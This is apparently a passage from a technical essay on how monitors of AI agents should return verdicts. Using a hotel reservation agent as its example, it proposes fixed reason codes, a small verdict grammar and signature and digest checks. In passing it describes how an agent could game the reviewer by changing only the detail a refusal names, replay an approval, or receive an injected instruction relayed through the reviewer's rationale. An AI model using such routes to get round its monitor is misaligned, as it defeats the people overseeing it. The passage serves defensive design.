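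Trębacz and colleagues found that, in OpenAI's internal use, Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. They don't compare this with refusals that came without a rationale, so some of these recoveries may be due to the standard instruction or to a second attempt. Still, a reason is likely to help when the agent has made an honest mistake. If the agent is told that the guest never asked to cancel reservation 4472, it can reread the email instead of guessing why it was refused.

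Giving reasons can also help an agent evade the monitor. If a verdict identifies the detail that led to a refusal, the agent learns where the boundary lies and might change only that detail to reach the same outcome. Trębacz and colleagues watch for agents that try to game the reviewer, and Codex's limit on refusals is partly a response to this. Even a refusal without reasons reveals something about the boundary, but the limit caps how many refusals an agent can collect.

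A free-text reason can also pass untrusted text back to the agent. Codex's reviewer can read tool outputs, and its rationale may repeat an instruction that someone hid in them. The agent has probably already read that instruction, but it may trust it more when it appears in the reviewer's explanation. The risk is smaller in Chrome, where the critic hasn't read the web pages.

The monitor may also have information that the agent shouldn't receive. OASIS lets the deciding program withhold the names of missing facts for security reasons, and NVIDIA warns developers not to put secrets in a verdict's supporting data.

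Fixed reason codes avoid most of these problems. The hotel could use five:

| Code | Meaning | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| `not_requested` | The guest didn't ask for this | Reread the email or ask the guest |
| `forbidden` | A hotel rule prohibits it | Pass the case to staff |
| `missing_fact` | The monitor lacks a fact it needs | Wait for the fact or pass the case to staff |
| `malformed` | The request doesn't fit the format | Rewrite the request |
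| `check_failed` | No valid verdict arrived in time | Try once more, then stop |

XACML has similar status codes for missing facts, syntax errors and processing errors, and keeps them separate from the decision. A choice among five codes carries only about 2.3 bits, and none of the codes can contain text written by a stranger.

Codes work less well for a coding agent, because only one part of a long command may be unacceptable. Anthropic's classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions, so a code could identify the rule, and a number could identify the part of the command that broke it. That would still leave out some useful explanations. The monitor can write its full reasoning to a log for people to read, and if the code doesn't tell the agent enough to continue, the agent can stop and ask someone who has access to the log.

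Sometimes a monitor can only warn the agent. If Claude Code's classifier flags what a delegated agent has done, Claude Code adds a warning to that agent's report. The actions have already run by then, so the enforcement code cannot stop them.

### A small verdict grammar

The hotel's verdict needs a request digest, a decision, a reason code and an expiry time. This grammar covers all four:

```
verdict  = digest ";" decision ";" expiry
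decision = "allow;ok" | "refuse;" reason
reason   = "not_requested" | "forbidden" | "missing_fact"
         | "malformed" | "check_failed"
digest   = 64 characters from 0-9 and a-f
expiry   = 10 digits
```

If the agent asks to cancel 4472, the verdict might look like this, with the digest shortened:

`7d3e…a90c;refuse;not_requested;1796479230`

The expiry counts seconds since the start of 1970, so this verdict is valid until 14:00:30 UTC on 5 December 2026. The grammar ties each reason to its decision, so a contradictory verdict such as `allow;forbidden` is invalid.

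Trusted code around the language model can write this line. The code fills in the digest and the expiry, and it supplies `malformed` when the parser rejects a request and `check_failed` when the model fails to answer. The model only chooses between allowing the request and refusing it for one of the other three reasons, which makes four possible answers, or 2 bits.

The enforcement code then makes five checks:

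1. The verdict came from the monitor, which a signature can establish.
2. The whole verdict matches the grammar.
3. Its digest matches the request that the executor is about to run.
4. The decision is `allow`.
5. The expiry time hasn't passed.

The action runs only if all five succeed.

| What arrives | Does the action run? | Code for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| `allow;ok` with the right digest, in time | Yes | `ok` |
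| `refuse;not_requested` with the right digest, in time | No | `not_requested` |
| `allow;ok` for 4471 when the request names 4472 | No | `check_failed` |
| `allow;ok` after the expiry time | No | `check_failed` |
| `Allow;ok`, or a verdict followed by a sentence | No | `check_failed` |
| Nothing | No | `check_failed` |

The framework should count failed checks separately from refusals, so that an outage doesn't make an honest agent look persistent. A failed check also shouldn't reset the count of refusals in a row. According to OpenAI's documentation, any result other than a refusal resets Codex's count. Read literally, that would include a timeout.

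The digest should cover a one-time number as well as the request, as in Santos-Grueiro's manifest. Otherwise, an approval could apply to an identical second request sent before the expiry time. The digest should also cover only text that the monitor received in full. The first Codex reviewer received shortened versions of very long strings, with a marker where text was missing and an instruction to be more cautious. The hotel's requests are short enough to send in full, and its framework can refuse any that aren't.

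A short expiry on the verdict leaves less time for the guest's status to change between the check and the action, but it can still change, so the booking system has to confirm the status in the same database operation that cancels the reservation.
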